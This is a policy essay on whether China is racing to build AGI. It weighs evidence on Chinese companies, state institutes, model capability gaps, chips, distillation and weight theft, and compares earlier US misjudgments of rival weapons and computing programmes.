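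Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, also calls AGI his company's ultimate goal, but his reason is more commercial. He expects AGI to do more than 80 per cent of what humans can do, and since wages make up about half of the world's output, he thinks it would create the world's largest industry. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has described his company's research on superintelligence and its aim to lead the world. According to jacquesthibs, by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea".

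Not every company thinks this way. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best systems are far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from early 2026, treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. On this account, Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, on getting people around the world to use their models, and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Government policy and limited access to chips are two causes. The mood may have changed since. By late 2026, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were starting to believe in AGI, though not yet in superintelligence.

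Companies can be in an arms race without help or orders from the government. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to write code as well as he does within a year. He keeps working because, if he stopped, rival companies would build the AI that ends his career anyway. He also thinks it would be terrible for Anthropic to control AGI, and wants to give advanced AI to everybody.

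The government has given these companies attention, but outsiders can see no sign of an AGI programme. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the annual work report that followed offered the AI+ initiative, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with AI. If Liang asked for help with AGI, he apparently didn't get it.

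Regulators have sometimes slowed the companies down. In the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while the authorities wrote rules and approved products. Companies still spend many hours testing models before release, mostly for political content. Such delays are some evidence that China isn't racing, but not proof, as the Skeptic treats them. The rules apply to what the public can use, so a laboratory can train a more powerful model while it waits for permission to release the last one.

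A race between companies would still matter to Washington. If DeepSeek built AGI first, the Party could probably take control of it, whether or not any official had planned to. The United States is in a similar position, since its government has so far left AGI to private companies. Neither government is clearly racing by the strict definition. An analyst who counts only a deliberate state race will therefore underestimate the danger that a megaproject is supposed to address, because that count leaves out the chance that a Chinese company builds AGI without a state push.

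### The state institutes in Wuhan

The best-documented case that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that American analysts watch large language models and miss state institutes pursuing AGI in other ways. Hannas was previously the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China.

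Their study describes two projects in the same development zone. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced an AI platform for local industry, science and commerce, which they presented as a basis for AGI under Chinese control. The institute and its partners built a large model called Zidong Taichu, and by 2024 the computing centre that hosts it was serving about 300 companies.

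The second project, at a Peking University institute founded in 2022, is developing a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that its developers say can hold millions of people. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to build AGI in China, and he believes that real intelligence needs a body or a realistic environment to learn in. In the simulator, software agents with built-in values act out social life, drawing on data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies or monitor the movement of crowds, while the AI learns from the society it helps to manage. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic science, included work of this kind in its 2025 guide to AGI research.

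This is state support for people who say they are building AGI, and it fits the official language fairly well. In March 2024 a vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, called for China to explore general AI through multiple paths, and the Five-Year Plan used almost the same words two years later. The drafters may therefore have meant something more specific than Costigan suggests, namely research into several possible routes to general AI through brain science, robots and simulation. Zhu's approach, which he sums up as "small data, big tasks", also weakens one of the usual arguments that there is no race, because the absence of giant data centres is poor evidence that a programme like his doesn't exist.

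But Hannas and colleagues go further, writing that AGI is a goal of the national government and that China and the United States are in a race to build it. Their endnote cites DeepSeek's description of itself, which can't establish the government's aims, and refers readers to an earlier CSET report for other institutions doing AGI research. The institutes also have a strong incentive to describe their work as AGI when they apply for grants, and much of what they offer the state is social control and better factories. Even if they all sincerely want AGI, a government can fund several speculative research programmes without racing, just as the US government funds research on ageing without racing to cure it.

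Zeng Yi, one of China's best-known advocates of caution, told *People's Daily* that slower would be safer. He works at the Institute of Automation, which is one of the state's main AGI developers and helped to start the Wuhan platform.

### Could China be hiding it?

We would expect dull public documents whether China had a secret AGI programme or was not racing to build AGI at all, so their dullness isn't evidence of a secret programme.

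Some of China's behaviour fits poorly with the theory that its government is trying to build AGI first. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numerical settings needed to run a copy) of many of their best models. Xi spoke in favour of open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, in what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes as his most substantive speech on AI so far. A government trying to build up a secret lead would normally want its companies to stop giving their work away. In *China’s AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng explains the openness as a way to win over foreign developers and poorer countries until China dominates from the outside in, as Mao's armies surrounded the cities from the countryside. That strategy is ambitious, but it depends on other people using Chinese AI. The state could still run a hidden project alongside the open companies.

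Finding no sign of a Chinese state programme should reassure Washington less if such a programme would be easy to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts out 60 per cent sure that China is racing, searches hard, and finds nothing. Assume also that she would certainly find nothing if there were no race. If a secret programme had an 80 per cent chance of escaping her notice, her estimate should fall only to about 55 per cent. If it had a 30 per cent chance, her estimate should fall to about 31 per cent. Both results are below the 57 per cent needed in the running example, though the first is only slightly below it.

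A large project that used the methods of today's leading companies would be hard to hide completely, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity, and researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. A smaller effort along Zhu's lines would be easier to hide, but his institute has so far publicized its work through forums and press releases.

### Who says that China is racing?

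ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy. It finds no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It also objects to the question, because "China" covers founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results and investors who can't decide. But its evidence was from early 2025, and it warned that this could quickly become outdated. The Five-Year Plan, Chen's article and the warning in *Qiushi* all came later.

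The Believer's best remaining argument is about money and chips. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and its chairman called large models a pillar of national security. The Skeptic answers that the money also covers robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and that state banks dislike risky bets. On chips, the Believer says that China would build giant AI data centres if American export controls allowed it. The Skeptic says that China already has enough chips for several, but has scattered them among small sites because nobody with money believes in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. If the Believer is right, China could start racing as soon as it had more chips, but if the Skeptic is right, it would mostly use them to automate factories.

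Neither the DigiChina contributors nor Hannas and colleagues estimate the probability of a race. ChinaTalk picks a winner but doesn't give a probability either.

When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a national AGI programme in November 2024, it had less evidence that China was racing to build AGI than there is now. DeepSeek's rise, the Bank of China's programme and the line in the Five-Year Plan all came later, and the Commission described Chinese strategy as seeking dominance in many industries. Defenders of its recommendation today can make a better case that China is racing than the Commission did, though still not a strong one.

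American AI companies have been among the most prominent promoters of the idea of a race, which benefits them by giving them an argument for government help and against regulation. OpenAI has claimed that China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. China's State Council did set a goal in 2017 of leading in AI innovation by that date, but that isn't the same as building AGI first. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the companies' position, however. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an essay that American companies should pace themselves, but warned that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed down too much.

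*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* looks at why such warnings persuade people. Zilan Qian, who wrote it and researches Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing makes Americans overreact to selective evidence, mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. Her main subject is the size of the American lead, but people could make the same mistakes about Chinese intentions. The 2030 goal is an ambition, the Bank of China's programme is a resource, and Liang is a single example.

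The same scepticism should apply to Chinese denials. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, from the state-run Global Times, presents China as calm, sensible and focused on AI+ while Americans panic. A Chinese official would presumably want foreigners to believe that whether or not it was true. ChinaTalk's Believer makes the same point about Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Instructions to officials are better evidence than speeches to foreigners, because the government needs officials to act on them. One of Xi's remarks to officials is evidence against a crash programme. In a discussion thread started by JumpCrisscross, a reader quotes a Jamestown Foundation report in which Xi complains that local governments always propose the same projects, including AI and computing power, and asks whether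 every province should be doing this.

### Signs that would change the estimate

ChinaTalk says it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and also changed their public tone. The combination matters because each half has already appeared separately without proving much. The Bank of China promised a lot of money for AI in general, and *Qiushi* changed its tone without announcing any programme.

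Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the national computing network in China's Five-Year Plan would send work to data centres with spare capacity, because China uses its scarce chips inefficiently. A hostile reader could mistake the network for the start of a megaproject, but a state racing to build AGI would take chips away from other customers and reserve them for one laboratory, or a few, for months at a time. The plan also raises the possibility of building very large computing clusters. Whether those would be evidence of a race depends on who gets to use them.

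Secrecy could also have an innocent explanation. A set of ChinaTalk scenarios, also called *China's Mythos Moment*, includes a "black box" future in which China's best model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. It cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Fear of hacking could lead to the same policy, as it did in the United States after Claude Mythos. It would be stronger evidence that the government was trying to build AGI first if leading researchers stopped publishing, or if Chinese companies that could safely use a model also lost access to it.

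A budget dedicated to AGI would be stronger evidence that the government is trying to build it first than a larger AI budget would be. A national fund with AGI as its stated purpose, a deadline and one organisation in charge would be very hard to explain as industrial policy. If other cities copied the Wuhan institutes' social simulator, that would mostly show that officials liked it as a way to govern. A large increase in funding for the institutes' AGI research, tied to targets, would suggest that the state had chosen their route to AGI.

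Official documents could also become clearer about AGI. The annual work report might mention it, or *People's Daily* might explain 通用人工智能 as AI that matches human experts. Analysts should also watch whether regulators begin to excuse a few favoured laboratories from safety tests and tell them to hurry. That loss of caution would meet the part of the definition of racing for which there is now the least evidence.

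## Could China reach AGI first if it tried?

Even if it tried, China probably could not reach AGI first unless it also stole American models or the United States slowed down. On most independent tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, and Chinese companies have far fewer chips. If the Chinese government decided to race, it could close some of the gap, but catching up would be easier than getting ahead.

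### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models up to December 2025 trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for late 2026, which is close to that average, and warns that the gap could reach nine months.

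The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which it chose before seeing any results. Two of the benchmarks keep their questions private. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap in July. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier at hacking.

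Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result on hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models whose weights anyone can download, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the best closed models. The institute tested them on 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated company networks, and estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in 2025. It warned that the result covered only hacking and didn't show that open models would soon match the large jump Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

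A stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out that same month and didn't match it. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so with about 20.

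### Why a few per cent can mean eight months

Other reports make the two countries sound almost level. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had found a gap of 3 per cent based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

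These figures can be correct even if the models are many months apart. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On its scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of solving any given task by about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves an easy task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 99 per cent of the time, a gap of under five percentage points. On a hard task that DeepSeek's model solves 20 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 78 per cent of the time. A benchmark of easy tasks will therefore show near parity, even if the stronger model is far better at hard ones.

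The actual scores follow this pattern.

| Benchmark in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (PUMaC) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | 32% |

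The hard tests are the better guide to who might reach AGI first, because AGI would have to do what current models often fail to do.

The percentage gap also depends on the scale used. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, a gap of 6 per cent. According to Epoch, the top score rises by about 14 points a year, so that gap equalled seven to eight months of progress. Bloomberg Intelligence says the gap fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 3 per cent in October, but Stanford, using other tests, was already reporting 2.7 per cent in April. In November, Ahmed cited scores of 65 and 47 from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28 per cent.

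Measuring the gap in months is more useful, but it isn't exact either. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at irregular intervals, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend, and get different answers. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months and eight points behind, though eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. A follower can be close in time but far behind in ability if the leader has just made a big jump.

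Rankings change even faster. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, also train for the tests by buying data on the benchmarks where they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, which describes the GLM-5.3 model as narrower than its American rivals.

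### Chips and money

China's main weakness is chips. Advanced AI needs specialised processors and memory fast enough to keep them supplied with data. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures come from a database of chip imports, so they may miss some chips China makes itself or smuggles in. Trade data suggest that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, enough for a serious project but not to change the balance between the two countries.

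China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's own choice. Brookings notes that when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. If Beijing were racing for AGI, it would probably lift those limits, but Washington could then stop the sales.

Chinese companies have partly made up for the chip shortage by building more efficient models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text and store numbers less precisely to save memory. But they publish many of these methods, so American companies can use them too, with more chips. Stewart also reports that the price of any given level of AI performance is falling extremely fast. That helps a follower reach last year's level cheaply, but it helps less with reaching a new level first.

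The gap in spending is also large. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The figures for Chinese companies are older and harder to compare. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, and Tencent's capital spending in 2024 was about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion). Together these come to roughly $50 billion a year, less than a tenth of the American figure, though the companies may have raised their plans since.

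Private investment in American AI companies was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index. Comparisons of private investment understate China's effort, because state funds and banks pay for part of it. The Bank of China's programme alone works out at about $28 billion a year. A determined Chinese government could find more money quite quickly, but it can't simply buy chips that other countries refuse to sell.

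### Do China's other advantages matter?

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, trains huge numbers of engineers, and collects a lot of data about its citizens. In her December 2026 essay, Qian argues that these advantages do little for frontier AI progress.

She points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that an AI company can't use power without chips to run on it. Cheap power makes less efficient chips more affordable to run, but it can't replace advanced chips.

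Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People tend to remember the exceptions, famous researchers who went home, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and researchers there have fewer chips for trying out ideas.

Qian says that laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western internet. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and companies such as WeChat's owner don't let outsiders collect their data. Raw data also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses text in bulk, fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026. Later training, which needs specialised exercises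 and feedback, rose from about 5 to 55 per cent over the same period. China's industry for producing that material is still young.

She is also sceptical that China's strength in selling AI, giving it away and spreading it through the economy will put it ahead at the frontier.

The best reply to Qian is that her figures describe a China that isn't racing. A government that wanted AGI above everything else could multiply salaries, pool ten laboratories' chips in one, and order companies to share their data. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, which could show weakness, or could show how much a small Chinese team can do and how much room it has to grow. Qian is also asking whether China could exploit a fairly short American slowdown. Over ten years, Chinese factories might learn to make enough good chips, and China's spare electricity would then be an advantage.

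Qian is probably right about the next two years or so, but less clearly right about the 2030s. This is awkward for advocates of a megaproject, because if AGI arrives sooner, there is more reason to hurry but China has less time to solve its chip problem.

### Pooling China's chips

China's computing power is divided among many companies and local data centres. If five American companies equally shared the 72 per cent of the world's computing power that is in America, each would have about 14 per cent. A Chinese state project that took over all of China's 10 per cent would have a little less than one of those companies, and would leave none for the rest of the Chinese economy.

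Still, such a project could save useful time. Suppose pooling tripled the computing power of China's best laboratory. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year, so tripling would equal about 14 months of growth. If extra computing accounts for half of AI progress and better methods for the other half, the project would gain about seven months, which is roughly the whole gap.

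The project would lose some of that gain while it merged rival teams and tried to make Nvidia and Huawei chips work together. A net gain of three to six months seems more realistic, and it could happen only once. Afterwards the project would still get fewer new chips each year than its American competitors.

China could probably hide an AGI megaproject's purpose and progress for a year or so, but hiding its existence for several years would be much harder. Satellites can photograph a huge new data centre, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. Researchers at Epoch have already published a study of one of China's largest, a Huawei site. Taking over existing data centres would be less visible from above, but thousands of customers would lose their computing power and rental prices would jump. A project with 50,000 chips spread across ordinary commercial sites might escape notice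 for longer, but it would also be much less likely to reach AGI first.

The published comparisons would do little to reveal a secret project, because they can include only models that outsiders can use.

### Copying or stealing American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of China's performance, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations.

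Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may leave weak spots. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's poor results at hacking. That would make sense if American companies block answers about hacking in their public products, leaving less to copy.

The measured gap already includes any gains Chinese companies have made by distillation. More distillation might narrow it by another month or two, while losing access could widen it by several. Ahmed lists the American crackdown among the reasons China may fall further behind. Distillation is hard to hide from the company being copied because it takes a very large number of questions, although developers can spread these over many accounts.

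Stealing a model's weights would be far more valuable. It could close the whole gap in a day, and save even more time if the developer hadn't yet released the model. If American companies' internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, a theft could save ten months. It might also go unnoticed, since the owner would still have its copy and the thief would have good reason to keep quiet. But China would only have caught up. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale and researchers to improve it, while its rival worked on the next one. To finish first, China would have to steal the last model needed before AGI and make better use of it than the company that built it, or steal AGI itself soon after an American company built it.

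### An American slowdown

If American companies stopped work for seven months and China carried on at its present speed, China would roughly catch up. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of their lead. A slowdown would therefore narrow the gap by at most one month for each month of American progress lost, and probably by less, because Chinese companies get some of their progress from American models and ideas and would have less to copy as they caught up.

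China could benefit from this without hiding anything. Secrecy would matter only if China had promised to slow down too, in which case a hidden project of even moderate size could be enough to take the lead.

The three routes are more dangerous together than separately. A pooled Chinese project could make full use of a stolen model, and an American pause would give it time to do so. However, the US government can influence two of the routes by guarding the models and choosing how long to pause.

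### What if AI speeds up AI research?

These estimates all assume that progress continues at roughly its present rate. If AI systems start to do most of the work of building better ones, a seven-month gap could represent a much larger difference in capability.

By speeding up research, AI could make a small lead permanent. Say an American company built a system that made its research five times faster, and a Chinese laboratory built an equally good one seven months later. The gap would still be seven months, but it would now represent 35 months of progress at the old rate. The Chinese laboratory's shortage of chips would widen the gap, because it could run fewer copies of its automated researcher and fewer experiments.

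Officials in Washington could also misread the same numbers and relax. An official who looked only at test scores would see an enormous American lead and might conclude that China was out of the race, when it was seven months from the same acceleration. If the American company then hit a limit that faster thinking couldn't remove, such as the time needed to build new chip factories, China could close most of the gap quickly. China would also gain much more by stealing the system just as it began to speed up research than by stealing a model today.

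A company would probably use such a system internally before selling it, so for some months the gap between public models might look unchanged while the real gap grew. This could happen in either country, but is more likely to happen first in the one with more chips.

### The odds if China raced

The running example gives China a 20 per cent chance of finishing first if it races (an even chance of being able to win, times a 40 per cent chance of winning if it is able). For AGI that arrives by about 2028, this looks too high. Pooling chips would probably bring China close but not put it ahead, so it would also need a well-timed theft, a long American pause or an unexpected discovery. About 10 per cent seems more reasonable, though that figure is a judgment. If AGI takes until the mid-2030s, 20 per cent or more is easy to defend, because China would have time to build up its chip industry.

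Suppose the chance that China is able to win stays at 50 per cent, but when it is able, it beats American companies only 20 per cent of the time. The added effect is then at most 0.20, and at 0.20 the break-even is 40 per cent. Washington would have to be at least 80 per cent sure that China was racing before building made sense, compared with 57 per cent in the original example. The public evidence about Chinese intentions is not nearly that strong.

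## How have earlier judgments of a rival's secret programme turned out?

American governments have badly overestimated some rivals' programmes and badly underestimated others. They feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was not close to building, and Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist. They also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and took almost two decades to learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The table also includes Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which Americans misjudged even though it was public.

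| Programme | What Americans expected | What was true | When they found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possibly a bomb in 1943 | A small research project on reactors | November 1944 |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 10–25, or fewer | September 1961 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | Japanese leadership in computing by the 1990s | Working machines that few people wanted | By 1992 |
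| Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | September 1949 |
| Soviet biological weapons | A suspected programme of unknown size | 40–50 facilities | 1989 to 1992 |

### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned Washington in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his colleagues and would have reached the same conclusions.

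He was right about what the Germans knew. But Hitler decided that same month against a crash programme, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Their estimate was a good one, since the Americans, with far more money, took about three years from that point.

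Starting the Manhattan Project was still a good decision. Even Belfield and Ruhl, who wrote their article to warn against needless arms races, think the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942. Nobody in Washington had evidence that Germany had given up, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it could justify the expense.

The project's leaders handled later evidence less well. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not progressing towards a bomb. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements, and could find no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wouldn't dismiss the possibility until somebody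 had explained away every report that pointed towards one. Groves also controlled American intelligence work on the German bomb, so he was judging whether the original reason for his own project still existed. A future AGI project could have the same conflict of interest if it had an in-house division for tracking adversaries, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes.

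The proof came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe and seized German laboratories, documents and physicists. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who recalled finding "irrefutable documentary evidence" in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. He found it in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. Goudsmit was less certain at the time than he later remembered, and Groves wanted more proof until the spring of 1945.

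The work went on because the bomb had acquired another purpose. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they meant to use the bomb against Japan. A year later Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, spoke to members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people, and the government had already paid for most of the factories. Nobody had agreed in advance to stop if the German threat went away. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos on realising that there was no race. People who think the bomb shortened the war will say that the others were right to stay, but they were no longer racing Germany, which was why they had started.

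### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

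The agencies corrected the estimate only in September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much more of the country. Their new figure, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, was 10 to 25 launchers. (Belfield and Ruhl quote the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who remembered the figure as exactly four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The published text doesn't give that number, but the CIA later decided that even 10 to 25 had been somewhat high.)

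The agencies had been right about the missile itself. They had monitored its test flights, and in February 1961 the CIA's Sherman Kent wrote that they were on "reasonably firm ground" about its performance. He called the evidence on how many the Soviets were building "fragmentary and equivocal" and said that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them anyway because the threat was so important and military planners needed figures to work with. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets could build a large force and would surely want one, and that finding no missile sites didn't prove there weren't any. In fact the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

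Each service tended to favour estimates that suited its interests. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, often argued for higher numbers, and the Army, which had none, for lower ones. In April 1960, 17 months before the correction, a working group led by an Army officer reported that the Soviets had only one operational site, the test range. This was much closer to the truth, but the official forecast had hardly changed by the November election. Another State Department document shows that the agencies' figures for mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125. Even after the correction, the Air Force insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963.

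The false alarm helped to justify a huge missile programme. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, all of them after the estimate was corrected. Belfield and Ruhl think the rush to build missiles hastened the point at which a president has only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981, at an international conference in Tokyo, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced plans for a ten-year project to build computers that would reason logically and understand ordinary language. The project began in 1982. Japanese companies had just overtaken American ones in memory chips, an industry the ministry had supported, and many Americans assumed the ministry would succeed again.

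Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck spread the alarm in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, which called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold the kind of AI the book promoted. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on intelligent machines. Rival American computer companies set up a joint research centre, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures.

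The Japanese project ended in 1992. Its researchers had built working parallel computers designed for logical inference, but cheap general-purpose machines had improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted them. Americans had assumed that Japan would achieve its goals, and had not asked seriously enough whether it had chosen the right technical route. The false alarm wasted relatively little money, because DARPA had military reasons of its own for the spending and some of it paid for useful work on speech recognition, parallel computing and self-driving vehicles.

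### The first Soviet atomic bomb

US analysts did not doubt that Stalin wanted an atomic bomb, but they misjudged how soon he could have one. In October 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 only "remotely possible", according to a memo reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. The agency repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their bomb.

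The analysts' main reason was that the Soviets seemed to lack uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich deposits in the Soviet Union, and the United States and its allies were controlling foreign supplies and restricting exports of equipment. But the Soviets had found usable ore in the Urals. They also held captured German scientists and stolen American designs, and they had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. The CIA based its timetable on the American project and gave these advantages too little weight. As late as 1950 its analysts didn't believe that spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets at all.

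A source inside a German chemical plant at Bitterfeld had given the analysts reason to doubt their forecast. From early 1947 the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium, at that purity, could only be for extracting uranium metal, and it was enough for about 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw that this implied two large reactors, but decided that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore to run them. They should have asked whether the calcium meant their ore estimate was wrong.

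On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. The monitoring network had been running routinely only since the spring, and natural events had caused its previous 111 alerts (Burr 2009). The CIA's analysts knew so little about the monitoring that on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it, they repeated their forecast that the Soviet Union would probably have its first bomb in 1953.

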